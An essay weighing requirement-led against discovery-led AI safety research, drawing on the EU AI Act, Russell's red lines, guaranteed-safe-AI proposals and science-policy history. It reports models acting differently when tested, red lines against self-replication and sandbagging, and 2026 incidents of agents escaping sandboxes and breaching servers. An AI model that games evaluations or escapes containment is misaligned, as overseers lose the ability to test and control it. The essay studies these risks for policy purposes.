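# Whether AI safety research should be set by specified requirements or technical discovery

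## What a research agenda is and who sets one in AI safety

AI safety research is technical work on keeping AI systems from causing serious harm, whether through misuse, malfunction or a loss of human control. A research agenda is the set of problems a group has decided to work on, in order of priority. AI developers, universities, government institutes and research funders have agendas. Some groups write them jointly. For example, Singapore AISI's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries.

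A research agenda can start from a requirement, a condition that a law, a standard or a company's own policy sets for an AI system or its developer. Requirement-led research works on the problems that keep current methods from meeting that condition. In discovery-led research, scientists choose problems that look promising or tractable, and uses and rules come later.

Suppose a legislature wants to stop AI models from helping anyone make a biological weapon. It could immediately require developers to show before release that their models give no meaningful help, and leave them to work out how, even if nobody yet knows. Or it could wait while researchers looked for ways to measure such help, and then decide what rule the measurements could support. In July 2026, Singapore AISI listed "uplift studies", which measure how much a model adds to a would-be attacker's abilities, among the most urgent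 research directions, together with practical thresholds for unacceptable risk. A legislature that took the first approach now would be requiring a measurement that specialists regard as unfinished.

### Requirements, evaluations and safety cases

An outcome requirement specifies a result and leaves the method open. For example, the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires high-risk AI systems, which would probably include a tool for detecting skin cancer, to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy". A process requirement specifies a procedure that must be carried out whatever the result. The same Act requires providers of high-risk systems to draw up technical documentation before putting them on the market. Outcome requirements are more likely to create research problems, since a developer can usually write documents with the knowledge it already has. The distinction is not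 sharp, however, because a duty to test is a process requirement that presupposes a worthwhile test, and developing one may take research.

An evaluation is a test of what an AI system can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards hold. One example is an uplift study. In a simple version, researchers give the model to one group of novices and only ordinary reference material to another, then compare how far each group gets. A capability threshold is a level of AI ability at which a policy calls for stronger safeguards. A company might write that once a model can guide an untrained person through making a known pathogen, it will not release the model without filters that outside experts have tried and failed to break.

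A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given setting. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) took this definition from a Ministry of Defence standard. The simplest safety case for an AI model is an argument from inability, which holds that the model cannot cause a harm because it failed every test of the dangerous skill. In 2024 AISI thought such arguments were sufficient for the severe risks it was considering, such as an irreversible loss of control. It also thought that nobody could yet write a full safety case for much more advanced models, although Anthropic and Google DeepMind had already included such cases as conditions in their plans. Anthropic listed "affirmative cases" in its sketch of the safeguards for one of its higher tiers, and Google DeepMind called for a safety case tested by a red team (a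 group that tries to break the safeguards) at one of its tiers. AISI proposed writing incomplete safety cases and using the gaps in them to identify what research was needed.

### From a law to a research problem

The accuracy rule in the AI Act shows how a legal phrase becomes a technical question. European legislators specified only the required result in Article 15, because EU product law leaves the technical detail to standards bodies, one of which is now drafting a standard on accuracy and robustness. Engineers must then turn that standard into a test, or work from the article alone until the standard is ready.

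Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2026), in *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?*, illustrate that step with an app said to detect melanoma with 99.8% accuracy. Melanoma is so rare in the general population that an app which always answered "no melanoma" could score about as well. The developer therefore has to choose a metric, which means deciding whether a missed cancer counts for more than a false alarm. The developer also has to balance that metric against others, find data that represent the people who will use the app, and set a pass mark. Each choice involves a judgement about acceptable harm as well as a calculation. When the paper was written, in April 2026, no adopted standard, benchmark, guideline or case law settled what "appropriate" meant.

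Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues expect the standard to explain how to select, measure and document metrics, but to let providers set the passing threshold. If they are right, the outcome requirement will be close to a process requirement by the time it reaches providers. There may then be nobody in particular responsible for researching how well a system must perform for a given use.

Similar difficulties appear when people try to turn the whole Act into tests. *From Obligation to Specification* (2026) describes translating legal obligations first into high-level requirements and then into low-level ones that an engineer can test. *MARLA* (2026) adds that this work needs lawyers to read the obligation, engineers to design the assessment and specialists who know the setting, and that nobody will be able to compare the results if every operator does it alone. One attempt, COMPL-AI, turned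 the Act's principles into eighteen technical requirements and, according to *VERA* (2026), tied twelve of them to public benchmarks. Explainability and corrigibility (roughly, a system's openness to human correction) have no agreed technical definitions, so work on them has to start with defining the terms before anyone can build a test. *Governance-as-Code* (2026) reduces the Act's technical obligations to 43 criteria that a computer can check, but it had to supply numbers that the legislators had left out. Its limitations section acknowledges that these thresholds are one team's reading of the law.

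The last link, from a failed test to a research agenda, is clearest in a study that predates the Act, *Towards Regulatable AI Systems* (2023). Shen, Tao and colleagues took two checklists for governments that buy AI systems, one Canadian and one from the World Economic Forum, and examined whether experts could verify each technical item. They did this because they reasoned that a requirement protects nobody if nobody can check it. One Canadian item calls for testing the data for unintended bias before launch. Experts can already measure whether a group is under-represented, provided the data carry group labels. But they cannot yet tell what a given level of disagreement among the people who labelled a set of traffic images implies for a car trained on those images, and the study lists this as a problem that needs new technical work. Other parts of the item lie outside computer science. For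 example, a hospital algorithm may predict the cost of care without bias and still mislead if the hospital treats cost as a measure of illness, because patients with poor access to care cost less.

### From a finding to a law

A research finding can also become a legal requirement after developers adopt it as a practice, a standards body writes the practice down, and a legislature makes it compulsory.

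Recent work on testing shows how a research finding can begin to shape policy. In February 2026 the International AI Safety Report, an expert review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, reported that some models can distinguish "between evaluation and deployment contexts" and alter their behaviour to suit, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*. By July Singapore AISI had made evaluations that resist this tendency a research priority, and it offered its list of priorities as a guide for funding, standards and policy. For the finding to lead to a law, evaluators would have to agree on a test that works even when a model can tell it is being tested, a standards body would have to specify that test, and legislators would have to require it.

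Research can also produce methods that developers don't put into practice. The Singapore agenda judges the science for dealing with child sexual abuse material and faked nude images to be comparatively mature, and identifies the obstacle as a lack of standardisation and adoption. It makes the same point about AI incidents generally, many of which it says developers could have prevented with existing methods. This counts against the assumption that developers will adopt good methods without a rule requiring them to, though it has little bearing on problems for which no method exists.

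Different actors control different parts of the process. Legislators decide whether a requirement is legally binding and whether it specifies a result or a procedure. Standards bodies write the details. Companies run many of the tests, and under the AI Act most providers of high-risk systems may assess their own conformity. Evaluation bodies, which are public institutes, nonprofits and firms that test AI systems or audit their developers, provide an outside check. Funders decide which open problems get money, and individual researchers choose which to work on, including some that no agenda lists. These groups overlap. The Singapore agenda had contributors from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, the British institute that tests those companies' models, and the EU's AI Office, though they took part as individuals.

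### The older debate about science and use

People argued over whether need or curiosity should direct research long before AI safety existed. In July 1945 Vannevar Bush, who ran the United States' wartime research office, sent the president *Science—the Endless Frontier*, a plan for science in peacetime. Bush (1945) wrote that scientists do basic research "without thought of practical ends" and that it is nonetheless "the pacemaker of technological progress". He argued that nobody can predict what a particular investigation will yield, but that some fraction of a large number will certainly prove useful, often in a field remote from the one where they began. Partly for this reason, he thought scientists should be free to choose their own subjects.

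Bush limited this freedom to certain stages. He wrote that penicillin reached the troops in time because the government had coordinated and supported its development, without dictating how any institution should do the work. Applied to AI safety, his view implies that researchers should find methods through free inquiry, and that a stated goal becomes useful once there is a method to develop.

Technology push is the idea that innovation starts in the laboratory and moves outward to products. From the 1960s, a rival account called demand pull held that innovation starts with the customer. *Pushes and Pulls* (2013) traces the rise of demand pull and its later absorption into models with several causes. In the simplest version of demand pull, the market supplied the ideas and research had "a merely reactive role", a phrase The Open University's *Market (demand) pull* takes from the innovation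 scholar Roy Rothwell. A legal requirement is a form of demand, since it makes developers want a method they might not otherwise pay for. The case for putting requirements first borrows from the demand-pull account.

The evidence for demand pull was weaker than its popularity suggested. According to AcaWiki's *The influence of market demand upon innovation*, David Mowery and Nathan Rosenberg reviewed the studies in 1979 and found that many had defined demand too broadly, left out basic research or measured the spread of inventions instead of their origin. They concluded that demand is necessary for innovation but not sufficient. In *Demand-pull, technology-push, and government-led incentives for non-incremental technical change*, Nemet (2009) found that inventors filed far fewer highly cited wind-power patents just as public policy was building a market worth billions of dollars. The industry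 had converged on one design, inventors doubted that the policies would last, and research funding was falling.

Wind power is an imperfect parallel because buyers could meet that demand with turbines that already worked, whereas developers facing a law that no existing method satisfies have nothing ready to use. The point about duration still seems to apply, since a company has little reason to begin several years of research to meet a rule that it expects the next government to repeal.

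Stokes (1997), in *Pasteur's Quadrant*, objected to treating understanding and use as alternatives. He classified research by two separate questions, whether it aims at fundamental understanding and whether it aims at a use. Niels Bohr modeled the atom to understand it, while Thomas Edison worked on electric light to make a product. Louis Pasteur wanted both understanding and use, and he laid the foundations of microbiology while working on spoiled wine, anthrax in cattle and rabies. Science and technology also influence each other. *Completing the Bush Model*, a lecture by Stokes, gives the example of Irving Langmuir, who became curious about the surfaces of electronic components that General Electric was making. He won a Nobel Prize for working out their physics, and his results supported the company's patents for years.

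If Stokes is right, the opposition between requirements and discovery confuses who picks the problem with who picks the method. A requirement can set the problem and leave researchers as free to choose their methods as Pasteur was. Some Europeans call such work "strategic research", which *The False Dichotomy*, in Issues in Science and Technology, explains as having a firm goal and flexible tactics. Timing is still a question, because a legal requirement takes effect on a set date, whether or not researchers have found a way to meet it, while a funder can support work towards a goal for twenty years without anyone breaking the law.

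### Where the positions divide

Hadfield and Clark (2023), in *Regulatory Markets*, expect that requirements can produce methods. They propose that governments set the objectives and that AI developers be required to buy oversight from government-licensed private regulators, while market forces and industry research supply the methods. The wind-power patents are a reason to doubt this. AI companies' own policies and existing laws offer more direct evidence on whether requirements produce methods.

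It is unclear whether anyone can write a sound requirement before the research is done. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) cites critics who argue that compliance with the AI Act depends on open problems in explainability, human oversight and cybersecurity, and others who doubt that anyone can measure compliance. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds a similar weakness in policies that would control AI through its chips, which assume technical feasibility without demonstrating it. A supporter of requirements can accept this and reply that requirements are meant to expose such gaps. The remaining disagreement is over whether developers would do research or paperwork until the gaps are closed.

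When a developer reports that no feasible method exists, a legislator without technical staff cannot easily tell whether the developer is right or prefers not to look for one. Stanford HAI's *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem* (2023) describes a "dangerous dynamic" in which a few private, self-interested actors know the risks and lawmakers depend on their expertise. It recommends outside audits under government oversight and mandatory reporting of harmful incidents, so that officials can check the industry's claims without having to match its expertise.

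## The case for requirements first

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, thinks legislators can require a result without knowing whether a method for achieving it exists. He made this argument in written testimony to the US Senate in July 2023, published as *Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing* (2023). Governments already require providers of nuclear power stations, aircraft, medicines and sandwiches, he noted, to show that their products meet stated safety criteria before selling them. Russell would apply the same rule to AI, and he wrote "If that's not possible, so be it" about providers who cannot show that their systems meet the criteria.

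The criteria depend on how much risk society will accept, which varies with the harm. Russell gave figures in a January 2026 online session for the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, which he heads. According to Stellar Moments' summary of the session, *Stuart Russell on Why AI Safety Needs a Voice Beyond Big Tech* (2026), he said people might tolerate an AI system impersonating a human once a month. For human extinction he suggested a limit of about one chance in 100 million per year, and contrasted it with a 20% probability of extinction. Even spread evenly over a century, a 20% chance is roughly 0.2% a year, more than 200,000 times his limit.

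According to Russell, AI companies say that they don't know how to meet any requirement on risk, and that governments therefore may not impose one. He replied that nobody would accept this argument from drug makers or the builders of nuclear power stations. He asked his audience to imagine an aviation industry that bred enormous birds to carry passengers. The birds keep eating the passengers, and when the regulator asks for evidence of safety, the companies say they can't give any because they don't know how the birds work. On this view, the companies' ignorance is a reason to withhold approval.

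Russell also accepts that the current way of building AI may never meet the standard. Developers train a very large neural network by adjusting its internal numbers until it performs well, and nobody fully understands the result. He suggested that this method may not be "feasible", because it doesn't support the guarantees people need. A strict requirement could therefore push developers towards a different kind of AI, as well as set research problems for people working on today's models.

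The argument depends on the assumption that society can do without the product. This is easier to accept when the risk is extinction than when the harm is smaller. Russell testified that systems which defame real people "cannot be allowed to remain in the market", after describing how ChatGPT had invented accusations against a law professor and a mayor. If regulators had enforced that rule literally in 2023, they would probably have had to remove every popular chatbot. Some people would have thought that preventing defamation did not justify this, even if they agreed with Russell about who should carry the burden of proof.

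Requiring developers to prove safety also raises the question of what would count as proof. At the 2026 ATxSummit, a technology conference in Singapore, Russell repeated that the onus should be on the developer. Computer Weekly's *AI safety cannot wait for a ‘Chernobyl moment’, experts warn* reports that Elham Tabassi of the Brookings Institution said at the same event that "the evaluation basis is thin". She warned that benchmarks do not always predict how a system will behave in use, especially if it behaves differently when tested. Even if thin evidence is the developer's problem, as Russell could answer, a regulator still has to decide which evidence to accept, and it could approve a dangerous system because of a bad test.

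### Red lines

In his testimony Russell conceded that nobody could yet write a useful criterion that would prohibit only the systems that threaten human existence. Regulators also could not require developers to follow an approved design, as they can with standard nuclear reactors, because no such design existed for AI. He proposed instead to ban certain behaviours, which he and others call red lines: copying itself, breaking into other computers, helping people make biological weapons and defaming real individuals. He also suggested prohibiting AI systems from revealing secret information from their training data, and requiring a reliable built-in way to shut down a system and all its copies.

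Russell described these outcome requirements as necessary but not sufficient, because a system could obey them all and still do harm.

Russell wants governments to enforce the red lines both before and after release. In September 2023 he proposed that they take an offending system off the market at once and fine its developer 10% of annual revenue, according to *Spies, scientists, defense officials, and tech founders can't agree* (Taylor, 2023). He also wants developers to prove compliance before release. He had already called for such proof for AI systems in general in his testimony, and he repeated the demand for the red lines in January 2026. Proving compliance in advance is much harder than detecting a violation. One confirmed case is enough for a regulator to know that a system has copied itself, but developers have no method for showing that one of today's large models never will, whatever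 a malicious user types. Stellar Moments acknowledges that numerical risk assessment remains impossible while nobody understands how these models work. Confirming a limit as low as one in 100 million by testing alone would also take an impractical number of trials.

Other speakers at the event where Russell proposed the fine worried that rules would quickly become outdated. David van Weel, a NATO official, wanted quick regulation but thought that rules based on the AI of the day would be obsolete in two years. Alex Younger, a former head of Britain's foreign intelligence service, said that laws are often out of date by the time they pass, and that heavy regulation could leave Britain dependent on China. Red lines partly avoid the problem of obsolescence because they prohibit behaviours rather than particular technologies. A ban on breaking into other computers would apply to both the chatbots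 of 2023 and the agents of 2026, although the tests for compliance would still need constant revision.

### Why a rule might pay for research

Russell expects red lines to make developers do more research on predicting and controlling their systems. This is technology forcing, in which a law sets a requirement that no existing technology meets in order to make firms develop technology that does. The United States did this with car exhaust in the 1970s.

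A small model, which is the author's own illustration, shows when the idea should work. Suppose a firm can spend an amount *c* on safety research. Let *q* be the chance that the government enforces the rule, Δ*p* the amount by which the research raises the firm's chance of complying, and *L* the loss if the firm fails and the government acts. The research pays for itself if

*q* × Δ*p* × *L* > *c*.

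Suppose a firm has annual revenue of $20 billion, so Russell's proposed fine would be $2 billion, and is considering a research programme that costs $100 million. If the firm sees a 50% chance of enforcement, and the research would raise its chance of complying from 20% to 50%, the expected benefit is 0.5 × 0.3 × $2 billion, or $300 million. This exceeds the cost, so the firm should do the research. The table changes one or two of these numbers at a time.

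| Situation | *q* | Δ*p* | *L* | Expected benefit | Worth $100 million? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credible rule, reachable target | 50% | 30 points | $2 billion | $300 million | Yes |
| Target almost out of reach | 50% | 1 point | $2 billion | $10 million | No |
| Firm doubts enforcement | 4% | 30 points | $2 billion | $24 million | No |
| Firm doubts enforcement, but would also lose $10 billion in sales | 4% | 30 points | $12 billion | $144 million | Yes |

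A larger penalty can make up for weak enforcement, as the last row shows. This may be why Russell wants to remove the product from the market as well as fine the developer, which he said would put the "existential risk on the company". But no penalty helps if research cannot improve the firm's chances, because Δ*p* is then zero. There is also a limit to how far a government can raise *L*. Ministers may hesitate to shut down a large employer or a service that millions of people use, and a firm that expects this will lower its estimate of *q*.

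A firm can protect itself in ways other than research. In the first row, a firm that does nothing faces an expected loss of $800 million, because it has an 80% chance of failing and a 50% chance of punishment. Lobbying that halved the chance of enforcement would save it $400 million, more than the research would. Russell complains that AI companies do something like this, calling publicly for regulation while their lobbyists try to "eviscerate the European AI Act". A firm might also find it cheaper to tune its system to the regulator's test. In the model, Δ*p* measures the chance of passing an inspection, which is the same as the chance of being safe only if the inspection is good.

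Courts, rather than a regulator, can impose the loss. In the January session Russell argued for making AI developers liable for the harm they cause. Software companies have long avoided such liability through their user agreements, and he mentioned a Microsoft licence that limits the company's liability to $5. In his view, liability would lead companies to buy insurance, and insurers would insist on safety measures. He noted that American insurers had set up Underwriters Laboratories, which certifies electrical products, after early domestic wiring caused fires and electrocutions.

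Under liability, legislators don't have to specify a technical standard in advance, but firms may not foresee the loss. Russell's example is Boeing, which he said bypassed certification to rush out the 737 Max 8. Two crashes killed 346 people, and he put the total cost at about $80 billion. A loss of that size should have justified extensive safety work beforehand, so Boeing presumably thought it very unlikely. A developer of advanced AI could make the same mistake, and the worst harms might leave no survivors, so no one could be held liable.

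### Deriving research problems from existing rules

A requirement can also guide researchers who face no penalty by showing them which methods are missing. Shen and colleagues used the Canadian and World Economic Forum procurement checklists in this way. Both checklists had already had some practical use. Canada's directive took effect in 2019, and officials have amended it three times. The Forum consulted 200 people and ran pilots in Britain and Brazil.

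The magazine version of the study, *Directions of Technical Innovation for Regulatable AI Systems*, takes each criterion in turn and separates what experts can already check from what needs new research. It assumes that governments can find qualified reviewers, so that every gap it identifies is a gap in methods. The main ones, apart from the checks on training data, are these:

| What the checklists ask for | What experts can already do | What needs research |
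|---|---|---|
| Monitoring after deployment | Flag unusual values of a chosen measure | Watching many measures without a flood of false alarms; noticing when a system that keeps learning starts to cheat |
| Transparency about the whole model | Build understandable models for data in tables | Doing the same for images and audio; making large models easier to inspect |
| A "meaningful explanation" of each decision | Find the smallest change to the input that would alter the decision | Deciding what counts as a small change when the input is an image or a text |
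| An objective that matches the policy goal | Break some complex tasks into simpler parts | Measuring whether a mathematical objective captures the goal |
| Protection of private data | Train models with a mathematical limit on what they reveal about any individual | Reducing the loss of accuracy this causes; stopping generative models from reproducing their training data |
| A human decision in high-risk cases | Refer uncertain cases to a person | Preventing people from trusting the system too much; handing over control safely in an emergency |

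The row on explanations shows how the derivation works. Suppose a bank's system refuses someone a loan. An engineer can search for the nearest imaginary applicant whom the system would have accepted, and tell the real applicant that an extra £2,000 of income would have been enough. The engineer has to define "nearest", which is fairly easy for income and age but much harder for a photograph, where changing a few pixels may reverse the decision without meaning anything to the person affected. A requirement for meaningful explanations therefore leads to a fairly precise problem about measuring distance between images. It also raises the question of what a rejected applicant or a misdiagnosed patient would find meaningful, which engineers can't settle.

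Before anyone wrote the checklists, researchers were already working on most of these problems, including privacy, interpretability and the correction of deployed models, and the study cites their papers. The checklists added a reason to work on particular parts of those problems and identified a user who needed the answer. The study does not show that any laboratory changed its plans as a result.

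Governments may also be weak customers. *AI Procurement Checklists* (2024), which examines how public bodies implement the same two lists, notes that agencies often buy AI to save scarce money and are under pressure not to make buying it too difficult. A supplier that knows this has less reason to fear losing the contract for failing a technical criterion. The checklists also call for value judgements that amount to policy decisions, which the official filling in the form may have no authority to make.

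Anka Reuel and colleagues made a similar argument about government policy more widely in *Technical Research and Talent is Needed for Effective AI Governance* (2024). They compared policy documents from the European Union, the United States and China with the state of the technology, and found that governments were proposing actions that relied on tools nobody had yet built. They wanted machine-learning researchers to work on closing these gaps, and governments to hire more people who could spot them while drafting policy.

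Russell's testimony also contains research problems of this sort. He noted that official documents use words such as "fair" and "representative" with several definitions or none, and he asked for precise definitions, perhaps different for each sector. In 2026, when the AI Act's requirement for representative datasets had been law for more than a year, he said he didn't think anyone knew what it meant.

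### Proving safety in advance

If developers must prove that a system is safe before they release it, they need a way to construct the proof. Russell's testimony lists several lines of research on AI that is safe by design. One studies systems that learn what people want. Another would confine an AI system to provably sound reasoning, so that it could not give a false answer. A third would build AI from well-understood components, so that engineers could work out the behaviour of the whole from the parts. He also wanted AI researchers to make more use of formal verification, which proves mathematically that a program meets its specification.

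David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues, including Russell and Yoshua Bengio, combined several of these ideas in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). Their approach has three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines, also mathematically, which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a proof, which others can check, that the system meets the specification if the world model is right. The guarantee can be a probability when certainty isn't possible.

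An AI system that controls an insulin pump is a simple example. The world model would describe how a patient's blood sugar responds to insulin, food and exercise, with a range to account for differences between patients. The specification might say that the chance of a dangerously low level must stay below one in a million per day. The verifier would have to show that this holds for every patient and meal the model covers. If it could not, engineers would change the controller or restrict its use. The regulator would set the limit and check the proof, which is close to the division of labour that Russell wants. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a British public funder, adopted the approach for its Safeguarded AI programme, with Dalrymple as director.

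The main objection is that the proof covers only the world model, which may differ from the real world. A system with a valid proof could still cause a disaster through a route the modellers left out. Medicine has usable models of blood sugar, but nobody has a comparable model of what millions of people will do with a general-purpose chatbot's answers. Writing the specification is also a problem. "Do not help anyone make a weapon" is a clear instruction to a person, but to turn it into mathematics someone would have to define "help" and specify which combinations of facts about chemistry are harmless.

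Supporters can reply that every safety argument rests on assumptions, and that this approach at least makes developers state them so that critics can challenge them. Developers could also begin with bounded tasks such as running a power grid, for which engineers already have good models. The reply is persuasive for such tasks, but less so for the general-purpose systems that worry Russell most, unless society is willing to do without those systems until engineers have good models for them too.

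Russell would like computers themselves to enforce the rule eventually. Software would carry a proof of its own safety, and the hardware would check the proof and would not run anything without one. Computer scientists have known how to attach proofs to ordinary programs since the 1990s, though few people use the technique. In January 2026 he said the specialists he had consulted were "reasonably optimistic" about the idea. It still depends on someone finding a proof that the AI system is safe.

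Russell's proposed sequence is closer to his opponents' than his slogans suggest. He told the Senate that researchers will eventually develop provably safe AI, "which can then be mandated", so a particular design would become compulsory only after it was discovered. Until then, his red lines would restrict what developers could release and give them a reason to look for one.

### Recent calls for binding standards

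Several groups have since asked governments to set limits first. In September 2025, more than 200 scientists, politicians and other public figures signed the Global Call for AI Red Lines, which asked for an international agreement by the end of 2026. *Over 200 Leaders Demand Binding Global AI Rules Before It's Too Late* (Jackson, 2025) describes their suggested route, in which countries would draft the red lines, scientists would publish standards for verifying them, and negotiators would later write a binding treaty. Research on verification would thus follow from a political decision.

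The signatories did not say what the red lines should be. Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for ‘red lines’ on AI* points to a statement from the previous year, signed by many of the same people, that did name some. That statement called for bans on AI systems that replicate themselves, seek power, carry out cyberattacks on their own or deliberately do badly in tests. The last ban illustrates the problem of verification, because the obvious way to check compliance is to test a system, and the ban covers systems that undermine tests.

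A month later the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning nonprofit, organised a letter calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people at almost all mental tasks. BetaKit's *Canadian AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton join global call* reports that the ban would last until there was "broad scientific consensus" that development would be safe and controllable, along with strong public support. The letter applies Russell's burden of proof to a whole line of research. It leaves open how anyone would recognise a consensus, and it gives developers a less specific target than a numerical limit or a named behaviour would.

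The most recent appeal, *An Open Letter on AI and Cybersecurity from the Scientific Community* (2026), is narrower and more practical. Computer scientists published it on 13 October 2026, after several companies had disclosed that their models had escaped from test environments and broken into other organisations' systems. In the worst case, in July, more than 1,200 experimental OpenAI agents got out of their sandboxes (the closed environments meant to contain them) and compromised servers at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and tools, according to *AI Experts Want AI Models Cut Off From Internet*. The letter had 420 signatories in its first days, including Bengio, and almost 500 by 24 October, according to Infobae's *Más de 400 científicos acusaron a los laboratorios de IA de negligencia* (2026). Russell also signed.

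The signatories made three recommendations. Organisations that develop, deploy or test models capable of cyberattacks should immediately contain them securely, starting by disconnecting them from the internet (airgapping). Governments and experts should set up an international body to standardise safe ways of giving models more access. Organisations should have to report containment failures to that body, which would record and eventually publish them.

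These proposals fill a gap in Russell's red lines. A rule that removes an offending product from the market does little about a model that escapes during testing, before it goes on sale. The letter applies to testing as well as deployment.

It also avoids the weakness of unreachable targets shown in the incentive model. Engineers already know how to disconnect a computer, so every developer could comply with the first recommendation immediately. An agent without internet access can do less and is harder to test realistically, which would give developers a commercial reason to fund research on better sandboxes and more predictable models, provided the new body let them reconnect once they had shown that these worked. The signatories call the right balance between access and containment "a significant challenge" and ask for more research on both.

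Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, did not sign. CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* reports his view that the incidents mainly reflect engineering failures, not existential risks. The disagreement is smaller than it appears. The signatories accept that one can see the incidents as ordinary cybersecurity lapses, and even someone who sees them only that way could support better sandboxes and compulsory reporting. The disagreement would matter more when deciding how much research should go to making models behave predictably.

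The letter calls for common "best practices" but does not say whether governments should make them legally binding. Its rule on reporting is firmer but includes no penalty. Governments disagree about whether new rules are necessary. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, told Reuters a few days before the letter appeared that the AI Act was sufficient to deal with rogue AI systems. In the United States, where most of the companies concerned are based, no federal law specifically governs these models, and the administration opposes binding rules that could slow innovation, according to NDTV's *Experts Urge "Immediate Changes" To Prevent Rogue AI*. Six large American companies had signed a voluntary safety accord at the White House a few weeks earlier, but it has no formal means of enforcement. For now, an American developer that ignored the scientists' proposed standards would mainly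 risk its reputation.

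## The case for discovery first

Many people who expect AI to need binding rules think research should come first, but they favor different policies depending on their reasons. Someone who thinks early rules produce only paperwork might want governments to fund research instead. Others think certain guarantees are impossible, and they might want governments to ban the uses of AI that depend on those guarantees, which is itself a strict requirement.

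### Rules that ask for unknown methods

Some people who work in AI governance think regulation can help only if it follows safety research. Officials sometimes ask a developer to prove that nobody will misuse its model, or that the model will always behave as people expect. Nobody knows how to prove either. The developer still has to submit something, so it describes its procedures at length, and an official who has no way to judge the document accepts it.

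The AI Act gives this view some support. It requires extensive technical documentation but doesn't require anyone to fund research in areas such as interpretability (the study of how a model arrives at its answers). *Beyond Benchmarks* (Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues, 2025) reports similar gaps in US and EU policy. President Biden's 2023 executive order called for "robust, reliable, repeatable and standardized evaluations" without defining any, and the AI Act leaves benchmarks for others to develop.

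The incentive model used earlier shows how paperwork can displace research. In its first example, $100 million of research was worth $300 million to a firm because it raised the chance of passing inspection from 20% to 50%. If a polished risk report costing $2 million would raise that chance to 45%, the report would be worth $250 million, given the same 50% chance of a $2 billion fine, and the firm would write it. The research would then add only five percentage points, worth $50 million. That is less than its $100 million cost, so the firm would have no financial reason to do it. If the inspector gave no credit for the report, the research would be worth $300 million again. Whether the rule produces research or paperwork therefore depends heavily on how well the inspector can tell them apart.

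*Finding the Evidence for Evidence-Based AI Regulations* (2024), by the Center for AI Policy, an American advocacy group, responds to a version of this argument, that governments cannot impose safety guidelines because nobody knows what the guidelines should be. The center considers the tests by the model evaluators METR and Apollo Research much better than nothing. It adds that even if the tests were worthless, governments could still make developers analyse their systems and report what they find, since later rules will need that evidence. The center thus accepts that early rules may produce mostly documents, but argues that the documents would be useful.

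### Guarantees that deep learning may not support

Stanovsky and colleagues, computer scientists and legal scholars at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, also make the more fundamental objection that a safety test is informative only if a causal theory connects its result to situations that the tester didn't try. American regulators crash cars mainly at 35 miles per hour (56 km/h). By Newton's second law, the force on a car depends on its mass and on how sharply it slows down. A slower crash produces less force, so a car that protects its passengers at 35 miles per hour should also protect them at lower speeds. Similarly, if biology suggests that the right dose of a drug depends on body weight, researchers recruit trial patients of different weights and expect the results to hold for future patients like them.

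Deep learning, the technique behind all the leading chatbots, has no comparable theory. A network may learn any pattern in its training data that improves its predictions. Researchers have found models that tended to answer "yes" to any question containing the phrase "Do you see a".

The paper's main example is a talking toy that should refuse dangerous requests. A regulator tests it with six questions, three of them dangerous. By chance, the dangerous questions all contain the word "help" and the safe ones don't, so a toy that refuses every sentence containing "help" gets full marks. That toy would still give a child instructions for building a bomb if the child's request didn't include the word "help". A longer test would rule out this shortcut, but the regulator would not know how many others remained.

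A mathematical proof would remove the doubt, and some of the research that Russell favours aims at one. Stanovsky and colleagues think such a proof is out of reach for large models. Even proving that a language model will begin every sentence with a capital letter, whatever the input, is NP-complete, which means that nobody knows a method for it that stays fast as the problem grows. But NP-completeness describes the hardest cases, so it doesn't rule out proofs about small networks or networks designed to be easy to check.

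They propose that regulators stop trying to certify models and instead sort uses into two tiers:

| Tier | Examples | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Malfunction would be too serious | Medical devices, border control | A human operator oversees every AI suggestion and is accountable for it, however well the model does in tests |
| Society accepts the risk | Games, spam filters | Warning labels tell users how the system may fail, as on cigarettes |

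The diagnosis is somewhat overstated, because random sampling can provide assurance without a causal theory. If a regulator draws *n* conversations at random from real use and finds no dangerous answers, it can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3/*n*. With 3,000 conversations, the limit is about one in 1,000. Doctors have long prescribed some drugs on this kind of evidence, without knowing how the drugs work.

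Stanovsky and colleagues object that developers who repeatedly adjust a model until it passes will fit it to the test. A regulator could avoid this by drawing new conversations each time, but it would learn little from sampling about what happens when people start using the model differently, or when someone searches for the rare request that gets past its safeguards. The permitted rate may also be too high. A service with 10 million conversations a day could give 10,000 dangerous answers daily and still be within a limit of one in 1,000.

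Russell could accept most of this argument, since he too would restrict the product until something better exists. The two-tier proposal also depends on unfinished research. Stanovsky and colleagues want further work on keeping human operators engaged, because an operator who approves everything becomes a "rubber stamp". Requiring human oversight now would mean requiring a result that nobody yet knows how to achieve reliably.

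### Planning a young field

In *The Republic of Science* (1962), the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi gave the classic argument against directing research from the centre. He compared science to a giant jigsaw puzzle that many helpers have to finish quickly. If a manager gives each helper a separate share of the pieces, hardly any will fit together. The helpers do better working in sight of one another, because each piece placed shows the others which steps are now possible, and no one needs to know what the picture is. A manager who directed every move would make the whole group no more effective than one person.

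Polanyi thought scientists work in the same way, by reading each other's results. He concluded that "you can kill or mutilate the advance of science, you cannot shape it." In January 1945 a BBC panel asked him and the philosopher Bertrand Russell what technical uses relativity might have, and neither could think of any. Several months later the atomic bomb exploded. Polanyi reasoned that if two well-informed people couldn't foresee an application that was months away, Einstein could hardly have aimed at it forty years earlier.

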